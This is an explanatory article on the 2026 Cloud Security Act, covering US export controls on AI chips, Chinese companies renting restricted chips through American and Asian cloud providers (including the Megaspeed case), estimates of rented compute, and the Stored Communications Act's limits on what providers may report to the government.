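# The Cloud Security Act: the Gottheimer–Moolenaar bill on rented AI chips

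## The June 2026 bill and the gap between selling and renting chips

The Cloud Security Act is a bill in the United States House of Representatives about foreign customers, above all Chinese ones, who rent advanced AI chips that US law restricts them from buying. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, announced it on 26 June 2026 with John Moolenaar, a Republican from Michigan who chairs the House Select Committee on China. Gottheimer formally introduced it on 30 June as H.R. 9546. The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) lists Gottheimer as sponsor and Moolenaar as the only cosponsor, and shows that the House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee.

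The bill would allow cloud providers (companies that rent out computers over the internet) to tell the Department of Commerce when they suspect that customers with ties to US adversaries are misusing their services. It would do so by adding exceptions to the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that limits when a service provider may disclose its customers' communications and records.

Gottheimer's office presented the bill, in *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), as a response to a workaround in which a customer in China who cannot buy a restricted chip rents time on one from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Moolenaar said in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) that the bill would require cloud platforms to verify the identity of their users. That is hard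 to reconcile with the June bill, under which reporting would be voluntary and whose official title mentions only "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government". Gottheimer's draft of January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would have required verification.

Both press releases describe the bill as closing a loophole in export controls. In June 2026, renting chips to a Chinese company was legal in most cases because of how the controls worked.

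### How export controls reach a chip

An export control requires a seller to get a government license before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain places, users or uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets out the system for products with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs that system. It writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, and keeps the Commerce Control List, which catalogues the products it controls. Whether a listed product needs a license depends on why BIS controls it and where it is going (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*).

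Every entry on the list has a classification number. Advanced AI chips are under 3A090, and computers and assemblies that contain them are under 4A090. Other entries, with ".z" in their numbers, cover further products that contain the chips, such as servers, so a seller can't avoid the controls by building a chip into a larger product. Whether a chip counts as advanced depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

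Once an exporter knows the classification number, it looks up the destination on a chart of countries, then checks the buyer and the purpose. BIS noted in its *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015) that the buyer or the purpose can create a license requirement even where the destination alone does not. In particular, most sales to companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that BIS has singled out, need a license whatever the product.

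An American-made item also stays subject to the controls anywhere in the world, however many times it changes hands. Some foreign-made goods are covered too, if they contain enough controlled American content or are made using certain American technology. The coverage of foreign-made goods is important here because Nvidia's AI chips are made in Taiwan.

Despite that breadth, a license requirement has to apply to a specific kind of event, and the statute defines only a few. In the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, an export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. A reexport is the shipment or transmission of an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. The chapter defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, and does not mention services in that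 definition.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export even when it happens inside the United States. But "technology" here means information, such as the know-how needed to make a chip, and a customer who only runs programs on a chip does not receive that information. BIS's regulations, *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) and *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), follow the statute closely on these points. A chip in a Virginia data center that does work for somebody in Shanghai has not left the country. It also cannot undergo an in-country transfer, because that term covers only transfers within a foreign country.

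### Why renting was not an export

A cloud provider owns or leases data centers and sells access to their servers over the internet. The most basic product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which gives customers raw computing power, storage or networking to use with their own programs and data. Someone who wants to train an AI model rents servers with AI chips, uploads the training data, runs the training program and downloads the result, while the chips stay in the data center. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, points out that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, still need a chip physically present, but that rented computing is more than enough for training the most advanced models.

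BIS took its position on rented computing long before AI chips were a concern. In October 2008 a company asked it how the export rules applied to cloud computing and to "grid" computing, a related way of pooling machines. In an advisory opinion the following January, BIS (2009) answered that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS concluded that a provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. Sending the customer controlled software or manuals would be an export, BIS wrote, but the provider is not the exporter of data that customers produce on the machines and take away.

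The company had told BIS that providers could not see which applications their customers ran. Much of the later argument about renting chips depends on the same point.

BIS extended this reasoning in two more opinions, which Latham & Watkins (2026) describes in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. In 2011, BIS decided that providers did not need licenses for foreign IT staff with access to customers' controlled data. In 2014, it decided that letting people use a program in the cloud, without downloading it, was not an export of the program. The law firm credits the 2014 opinion with allowing the online software business to grow without treating every customer interaction as a possible export. It also cautions that BIS was answering specific questions on specific facts and never intended the opinions as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

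They carried over to AI chips anyway. Starting in 2022, BIS issued a series of rules to stop shipments of the most powerful chips to China, but those rules generally left Chinese companies free to use the same chips remotely. In January 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) still said that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports.

However, BIS had pointed out in 2009 that a separate rule governs what Americans do, whatever they sell. US persons need a license for any service they know will directly assist with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) said that under such rules an American company may need a license to support the training of an AI model for a party headquartered in China, if it knows the model will serve weapons of mass destruction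 or military intelligence. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS warned exporters against deliberately avoiding information to escape a license requirement.

This limit is narrower than it may sound. According to Tan, cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy. And a Chinese company that rents chips to train an ordinary commercial model gives its provider no particular reason to suspect a link to missiles or spying.

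What BIS can do also depends on where the chips are. If shipping American chips to a data center abroad requires a license, BIS can grant it on condition that the operator keeps certain customers out. A similar restriction already existed in 2009. License Exception APP, a standing permission to export certain computers, barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, whether in person or over a network. When asked whether the ban applied to cloud computing, BIS replied that it did not where many machines shared the work and nobody could tell which of them a given user was on.

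Tan, writing in May 2026, found that BIS had not historically used its power over foreign data centers to restrict renting. He suspects this was strategic, because renting lets the US government see what Chinese technology companies are doing, earns money for American providers, and leaves Washington something to restrict later. He is inferring a motive from inaction, however, and neglect or industry pressure could have produced the same result. The explanation is simpler for data centers inside the United States, where there is no export license to attach a condition to.

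### One thousand chips, first refused and then rented

Suppose a Chinese AI company orders 1,000 chips from an American seller, and the chips are of a kind that BIS will not license for China. Shipping them to Shanghai would be an export, and the seller needs a license to export chips classified as 3A090 to China. The seller applies, BIS refuses, and the chips are not shipped. So far, the sales rules have worked as BIS designed them to.

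Meanwhile, an American cloud provider has bought 1,000 identical chips and installed them in a data center in Virginia. It needed no export license because the chips were for use in the United States. The Chinese company opens an account, rents all 1,000 chips and connects from Shanghai. It uploads its data, trains its model for a few weeks and downloads it.

| Step | Do the sales rules require a license? |
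|---|---|
| Seller ships 1,000 chips to the company in Shanghai | Yes, and BIS refuses it |
| US cloud provider buys 1,000 identical chips for Virginia | No: the chips are for use inside the United States |
| The company rents those chips from Shanghai | No: the provider sells a service and ships no item |

When the customer downloads its work at the end, data leaves the United States, but by the reasoning of the 2009 opinion the provider is not the exporter of what its customer has made. BIS wrote that the customer cannot be the exporter either, because under the regulations an exporter is a person in the United States.

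Unlike a buyer, a renter has to keep paying, cannot resell the chips or take them apart, and loses access if the provider closes the account. But the company can still train a model by renting the same number and type of chips that BIS had refused to let it buy.

Different rules would apply if the data center were in Malaysia. Sending American chips there is an export, so BIS can use the power described above. If the Malaysian operator later used the chips to train models for a Chinese party, BIS said in May 2025 that this may be an in-country transfer, which needs a license if the operator knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use. A Chinese company with an American subsidiary could also have the subsidiary buy the chips and run them in Virginia. As Tan notes, sales to companies operating in the United States are not exports, even when the parent is foreign. The gap inside the United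 States therefore extends somewhat beyond renting.

The Cloud Security Act would make it lawful for the provider in Virginia to report its suspicions about its customer to the Commerce Department and to share some of the customer's data. It would not add a license requirement to any of these transactions.

### What Chinese companies could buy in June 2026

The example assumes that BIS refuses the application, but in June 2026 some applications had a better chance of approval. BIS applied a "presumption of denial" to exports of the most powerful chips to China, meaning that it would normally reject an application. This presumption also covered Nvidia's H200, its second-best AI chip, until a BIS rule of 15 January 2026 moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review. The conditions included testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, and a 25% tariff applied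 when the chips entered the country on their way to China. The controls that Gottheimer and Moolenaar had in mind were therefore looser in mid-2026 than a year earlier, at least for chips one step behind the best.

The administration had just moved in the other direction on sales to Chinese companies outside China. Since November 2023, BIS had required a license to export advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applied wherever the recipient was located, so exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia also needed a license.

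A change of policy then made the status of that requirement unclear. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export the most advanced chips anywhere in the world and placed the 2023 requirement for those chips in the same section of the regulations. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule, but it did not formally repeal it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) still listed the rule as unrepealed a year later. Exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had also gone unenforced. A Reuters report that NTD carried as *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) described the result as a potential loophole, created by the Commerce Department, that may have led companies to export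 Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin processors to Chinese firms abroad.

The department answered the question on 31 May 2026, when BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement was still in force for all destinations outside the United States. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that BIS was only clarifying rules in place since 2023. On 17 June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance applied both to the chips and to computers and other products containing them.

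Sellers could not rely on a delivery address in a friendly country to show that a sale was allowed. Greenberg Traurig, in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026), advised exporters to find out who ultimately owned each customer before shipping, and read BIS's pointed reference to voluntary self-disclosure as a possible sign of tougher enforcement. BIS let "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise followed the rules keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, observed that the agency had not defined "bona fide."

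They also noted that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found on 12 May that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until the administration submitted it to Congress. The office cannot make BIS enforce anything, so the finding probably changed little in practice, but it added to the confusion over which requirements exporters had to obey.

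Moolenaar welcomed the administration's move on 2 June. In a statement from the Select Committee on China, he said that a Chinese company anywhere in the world is subject to the Chinese Communist Party's national security laws and should never get chips that its parent company cannot legally buy. He also promoted another of his bills, the SCALE Act, which he described as setting a clear standard for export controls.

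The guidance covered only sales. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur could no longer buy Blackwell chips, but it could still rent them from an operator in Malaysia or a provider in Virginia, and the guidance gave it a stronger reason to do so.

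## What is known about Chinese companies renting restricted chips

Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips for years when BIS issued its guidance in May 2026. Journalists uncovered most of the known cases, usually from procurement records or from unnamed people who knew about a deal. Renting has left less of a public record than smuggling because it was mostly legal, whereas smuggling cases can end in indictments that set out who did what.

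The Cloud Security Act would change what cloud providers may disclose under US law. That law generally does not limit what a company operating only in Japan or Malaysia may disclose, so it matters whether the provider in each case was American and whether the data center was in the United States.

### Renting from American companies

When the H100 was still Nvidia's current AI chip, The Information reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia's best chips from the American cloud provider Oracle for use inside the United States. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, sought a similar deal from other providers. Alibaba and Tencent, which run their own clouds, talked with Nvidia about getting chips for data centers they would operate in the United States.

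Two smaller American cloud companies declined to rent H100s to Chinese customers because doing so "seemed to go against the spirit" of the US restrictions, according to TweakTown's *Loophole*, which summarizes the same reporting.

3dtested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* describes a much smaller case, in which Shenzhen University spent about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account with access to H100s and previous-generation A100s. The university bought the account through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, so Amazon may not have known who was using the chips. Zhejiang Lab, which was developing a language model called GeoGPT, considered spending a similar amount but did not.

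The university spent far too little to train a leading model. But Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, points out that the case came to light only because Reuters journalists combed through Chinese procurement documents.

American companies also rent out chips in other countries. Osawa and Holmes, in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, reported that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were offering Chinese companies, including AI startups, access to Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. A more recent and probably much larger example is a cluster involving ByteDance and Oracle in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats this cluster as the biggest variable in its estimate of Chinese remote access.

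Tan thinks Chinese companies are probably still renting chips inside the United States, but he finds much less information about this than about renting elsewhere. He suspects they prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

### Renting from companies in Asia

The best-documented deals are with Asian providers. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia. They leased the computing power from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware (*Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*).

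Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) says the offshore servers ran on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China and that was weaker than its best chips. The Trump administration restricted H20 sales in April 2025, and the Financial Times' sources said training abroad increased steadily afterwards. OODAloop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* quotes a Singapore data center operator who called the arrangement "all legally compliant."

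INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data center. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was training AI for finance and science. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. Tan, who recounts both cases, says that Chinese customers have signed contracts of five to seven years reserving much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia.

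The largest deal with a reported number of chips was still a plan when it became public. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) put the total at roughly 36,000 B200s, or 72 per system, and the possible hardware cost at more than $2.5 billion. Aolani said it was then operating only about $100 million of hardware, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026).

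Fortune (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, built AI models on Nvidia chips there and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports. A provider that looked only for connections from China would have missed these engineers.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American ones. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted chips illegally and of also using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS's enforcement arm began a review a few days later. Its staff were listing the countries from which smugglers move chips into China and, separately,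 the countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. Enforcement offices do not usually survey legal activity such as remote use, and the review suggests that BIS did not already have good information about it.

The House Select Committee on China had been investigating Nvidia's sales to China and Southeast Asia since April 2025, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. The committee has also warned that China-aligned entities are exploiting gaps in the rules to reach sensitive US technology, but this general warning adds little to the individual cases.

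DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, trained in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the US bans, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*. The Information later reported that DeepSeek was also using thousands of smuggled Blackwells. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* says that smugglers had moved those chips from Southeast Asian data centers into China. DeepSeek's reported use of smuggled chips would be a straightforward export violation, whereas ByteDance's chips were to stay in Malaysia.

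### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore "neocloud", a newer kind of cloud company that specializes in AI chips. It rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese customers, and US authorities suspect that it also diverted chips to China without a license.

Megaspeed split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, in 2023. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed made most of its early purchases through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions for aiding the Chinese military, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of the New York Times' reporting.

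Reports differ widely on how much Megaspeed bought:

- The New York Times put its chip purchases at $2 billion in October 2025.
- A headline in The Information attributes more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China to the ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, who is not related to him.
- Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China.

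The gap is more likely to come from differences in what the reports count than from later purchases. One report may count only completed purchases, for example, while another counts all the deals that Alice Huang helped arrange. Later purchases probably do not explain the gap because, as the Commerce and Justice Departments said in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, before any of these figures appeared.

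According to the same official statement, described in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

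In December 2025, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported billions of dollars' worth of chips that did not appear to match what was running in its known data centers (Cryptopolitan, *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, 2025). The missing chips could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or in a data center the reporters did not know about.

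US investigators were asking whether Megaspeed had moved chips into China and whether it was really a Chinese company despite its Singapore registration. If it was, the 2023 license requirement would have covered its purchases even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it follows US export controls and cooperated with the US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). An Nvidia spokesperson said in December 2025 that the company had found no evidence of diversion, MEXC reported. Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed six months earlier, which is odd if it had found no such evidence, although it may have stopped as a precaution.

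On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed, its parent and its subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Malaysia was also investigating the local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, for possible diversion. Faisal's *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (2026) reports that Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts of capacity from DayOne, a data center operator, and that DayOne decided to end the relationship within 90 days.

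Five days after the listing, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed restricted Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. Neither that report nor the official statements establish that the chips came from Megaspeed's stock. A week before the listing, the two departments were still referring to criminal conduct that "may have occurred."

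### Which cases the bill could bring to light

| Customer | Provider | American provider? | Data center in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (older report) | Oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Shenzhen University | Amazon, through Yunda | Yes | Not known |
| ByteDance (Johor cluster) | Oracle | Yes | No |
| Various Chinese companies | Google and Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Operators in Singapore and Malaysia | No | No |
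| INF Tech | Indonesian data center | No | No |
| Tencent | Japanese provider | No | No |
| ByteDance (planned) | Aolani Cloud | No | No |
| Moonshot (accusation only) | Unnamed party in Thailand | Not known | No |
| Chinese customers of Megaspeed | Megaspeed | No | No |

Only the older ByteDance case clearly involves both an American provider and a U.S. data center. Reporters gave chip counts for three deals: INF Tech's, Tencent's, and ByteDance's with Aolani. All three involve foreign providers, and the Cloud Security Act would do little to expose such deals. It would also do little about Megaspeed, since the company is not American and the main accusation against it concerns shipments.

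However, the table lists only the cases journalists found, and they may have found more in Southeast Asia because more people there were willing to talk. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. If those shares are large, the bill could matter more than the known cases suggest.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

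Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.5. The measure ignores memory and software, but it lets researchers add up different kinds of hardware.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, used it to estimate all the computing power available to Chinese companies:

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
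|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

On these figures, remote access provides about 36% of the 2.8 million total, more than any other source. To estimate remote access, ChinaTalk assigned a range of possible sizes to each known overseas cluster, added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from those ranges. The result depends heavily on the multiplier and the size of the Johor cluster, and ChinaTalk calls this part of the estimate "the mother of all uncertainties."

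In a separate analysis for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing power China's AI industry needs and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement makes the total somewhat more credible, but it does not show how much of the total is rented, and Corvino acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound comes from reported Chinese rentals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. For the upper bound, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that do not run clouds, and the computing power set aside for leading American AI developers. The upper bound therefore covers everything that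 anybody could rent and is not a plausible estimate of China's share.

Both estimates are of capacity rather than use. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models remotely on rented chips. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can do this at large scale, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Its argument is unconvincing because training requires fast connections among the chips in a data center, while the connection to the customer can be slow. The size of each cluster is probably a more serious limit, since a million chips scattered over dozens of sites are less useful for training than the same number in one place.

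Smuggling may be nearly as large a channel as renting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The Cloud Security Act does not address smuggling, which is already illegal. Estimates of Chinese computing power can mislead if they omit either channel. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* says that Epoch AI's totals for China leave out both.

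### Tighter supply in November 2026

All of these estimates predate a sudden tightening in early November 2026, when Nvidia told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their business had to come from outside China, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Chinese companies feared that new US restrictions would follow the Megaspeed affair. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that some contacted overseas data centers to reserve capacity and that a major Chinese cloud provider discussed doing the same.

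Later that month, BIS issued a rule on chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that by 26 November, sellers of Nvidia chips were telling neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies.

Tan had predicted in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent chips inside the United States instead. If he is right, more of the renting will move to providers that the Cloud Security Act covers.

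### Does renting help or harm the United States?

Some analysts think the United States gains from letting Chinese companies rent, because a provider can monitor a renter's account and close it. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a submission from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends monitoring renters and restricting their access when necessary. It warns that a blanket ban would reduce American providers' market share and give China another reason to develop its own chips.

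Nvidia makes a commercial version of the argument. After the reports about ByteDance and Aolani, a spokesperson said that the export rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design" and that winning their business would decide the AI race, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*. Nvidia profits from those sales, but that does not make the argument wrong.

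Tan adds that Washington can cut off access only once and may want to wait. China makes 93% of the world's magnets and could retaliate by, for example, restricting their export. He also notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. This last point applies less to Tencent's 15,000 chips, and less still to the totals that ChinaTalk and King estimate.

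The main reply is that providers, by their own account, have generally not monitored their customers. US intelligence agencies have legal authority to collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad, and may know more than they reveal, but that authority helps less when the provider is Indonesian. The public record does not suggest close supervision. It was reporters who found Shenzhen University's account, and BIS began mapping remote access only in August 2026.

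Renting may not keep China dependent on American chips. Beijing has been pressing its technology companies to use Chinese chips anyway, and supporters of restrictions argue that rented American chips help those companies compete in the meantime. Tan also reports the argument that if Chinese companies can rent the best chips without limit, Beijing has less reason to make concessions to buy them.

The events of November offer evidence for both sides. Chinese companies would not have hurried to reserve Nvidia capacity if they had good substitutes, and a few American decisions were enough to threaten their supply. But refusing to sell new chips to a neocloud leaves its existing chips running, and the hurry to reserve capacity shows that customers may act before a cutoff takes effect. Downing also reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips rose to $2.8 million, which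 suggests that some customers may turn to smuggled chips.

The case for renting is strongest if the government knows who the customers are. GovAI's proposal depends on monitoring, and ChinaTalk, which is much more worried about Chinese access, also wants providers to report their Chinese customers. The Cloud Security Act would allow American companies to make such reports but would not require them to.

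## The ban on disclosing customer data and the exceptions the bill adds

The Stored Communications Act currently forbids American cloud providers to give the government most information about a customer unless the government has first served a subpoena, court order or warrant. The Cloud Security Act would add two exceptions. Both are tied to the export control rules, which makes the bill narrower than its sponsors' statements suggest.

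### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

The statute covers two kinds of business. An electronic communication service, such as an email company, lets people send and receive messages. A remote computing service, as the U.S. Code defines it, provides the public with computer storage or processing over a communications network. Congress wrote that definition long before anyone rented AI chips, but it fits the business well. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) found that the definition very closely matches the Commerce Department's definition of IaaS. Salgado was Google's director of law enforcement and information security for 13 years, and Litt was the top lawyer in the office of the Director of National Intelligence.

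Section 2702(a), in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* chapter, contains three prohibitions:

- A messaging provider may not knowingly disclose the contents of a stored communication to anyone.
- A remote computing provider may not knowingly disclose to anyone the contents of what it stores or processes for a customer.
- Neither kind of provider may knowingly give a "governmental entity" a record or other information about a customer.

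Contents are the substance of what a customer sends or stores. For an AI company that rents chips, they would include its training data and code. They would probably also include the finished model, because the ban also covers material the provider's computers create by processing what the customer sent. Records are information about the customer and the account, such as name, address, payment method, connection times and network addresses.

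Some information is hard to classify as either contents or records. BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, concluded that facts about a training run, such as its start date and the number of operations it used, could be either, depending on whether they reflected the substance of a communication.

The ban on disclosing records applies only to disclosures to governmental entities, which the statute defines as federal, state or local bodies in the United States. The statute therefore bars Amazon from giving BIS a list of its Chinese customers, but not from giving the same list to Nvidia or a newspaper.

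The government can still demand the information. Elana Tyrangiel told the House Judiciary Committee that section 2702 covers what providers disclose voluntarily and section 2703 covers what the government can compel them to disclose (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Elana Tyrangiel Testifies*). According to BSA, a subpoena is enough for basic subscriber information such as a name and means of payment, while other records require a court order and contents require a warrant. US authorities can also demand data that an American provider keeps in Malaysia, because a 2018 law made clear that they can compel a provider within their jurisdiction to hand over data wherever it is stored (Daskal, 2026, *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*).

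However, an agency has to know whose records to ask for, and a provider can't suggest a name because that would disclose information about a customer.

### What providers may already report

Sections 2702(b) and (c) list the exceptions for contents and records respectively. FindLaw reproduces both lists in full, and the entries that could matter to a provider with a suspicious customer are these:

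| Existing exception | Contents? | Records? | Use for a report to Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena, court order or warrant | Yes | Yes | Only once the government has asked |
| Consent of the customer | Yes | Yes | Only if the customer has agreed |
| Running the service, or protecting the provider's rights or property | Yes | Yes | Mainly fraud or attacks on the provider |
| Emergency with danger of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes | Rare |
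| Material found by accident that appears to concern a crime | Yes | No | Law enforcement agencies only |
| Disclosure to someone outside government | No | Yes | None |

The remaining exceptions concern the recipients of messages, the companies that forward them, reports of child sexual exploitation, and orders from certain foreign governments.

The exception for the provider's rights or property is the most promising of these. If a customer opens an account with a stolen credit card or breaks into other customers' machines, the provider has been wronged and may disclose what it needs to protect itself. Shenzhen University's use of an Amazon account through an intermediary might also qualify, if the arrangement broke Amazon's terms.

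But the disclosure has to be "necessarily incident" to the protection. A provider can usually protect itself from a customer who breaks the terms by closing the account, without telling the government anything. A Chinese company that gives its real name, pays its bills and trains a commercial model has not harmed the provider. A provider might argue that it was protecting its property from future fines for breaking export rules, but that argument is weak if renting out the chips broke no rule, as was generally true in mid-2026.

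A provider could get customers' consent to disclosure by writing into its contracts that it will report certain uses to the Commerce Department. A court might doubt that a sentence buried in standard terms amounts to real consent, and the clause would put off foreign customers with nothing to hide. But a clear clause seems feasible in a negotiated contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The exception for apparent crimes covers contents but not records. An engineer who came across evidence of a crime could pass it on, but the statute has no matching exception for the customer's billing details. The provider must also have obtained the material inadvertently, so the exception doesn't cover anything the provider found by looking for it.

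Lawyers reviewed these exceptions in 2024, after the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. BSA found none that seemed to cover such reports. SIIA (2024), another technology trade group, reached the same conclusion about names, addresses and payment details. Both groups had an interest in this reading because they represent companies that did not want the new duty. But Salgado and Litt agreed with it, and so did the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a privacy organization, in its *Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024). CDT added that a president's declaration of a national emergency does not by itself make serving foreign customers an emergency under the statute.

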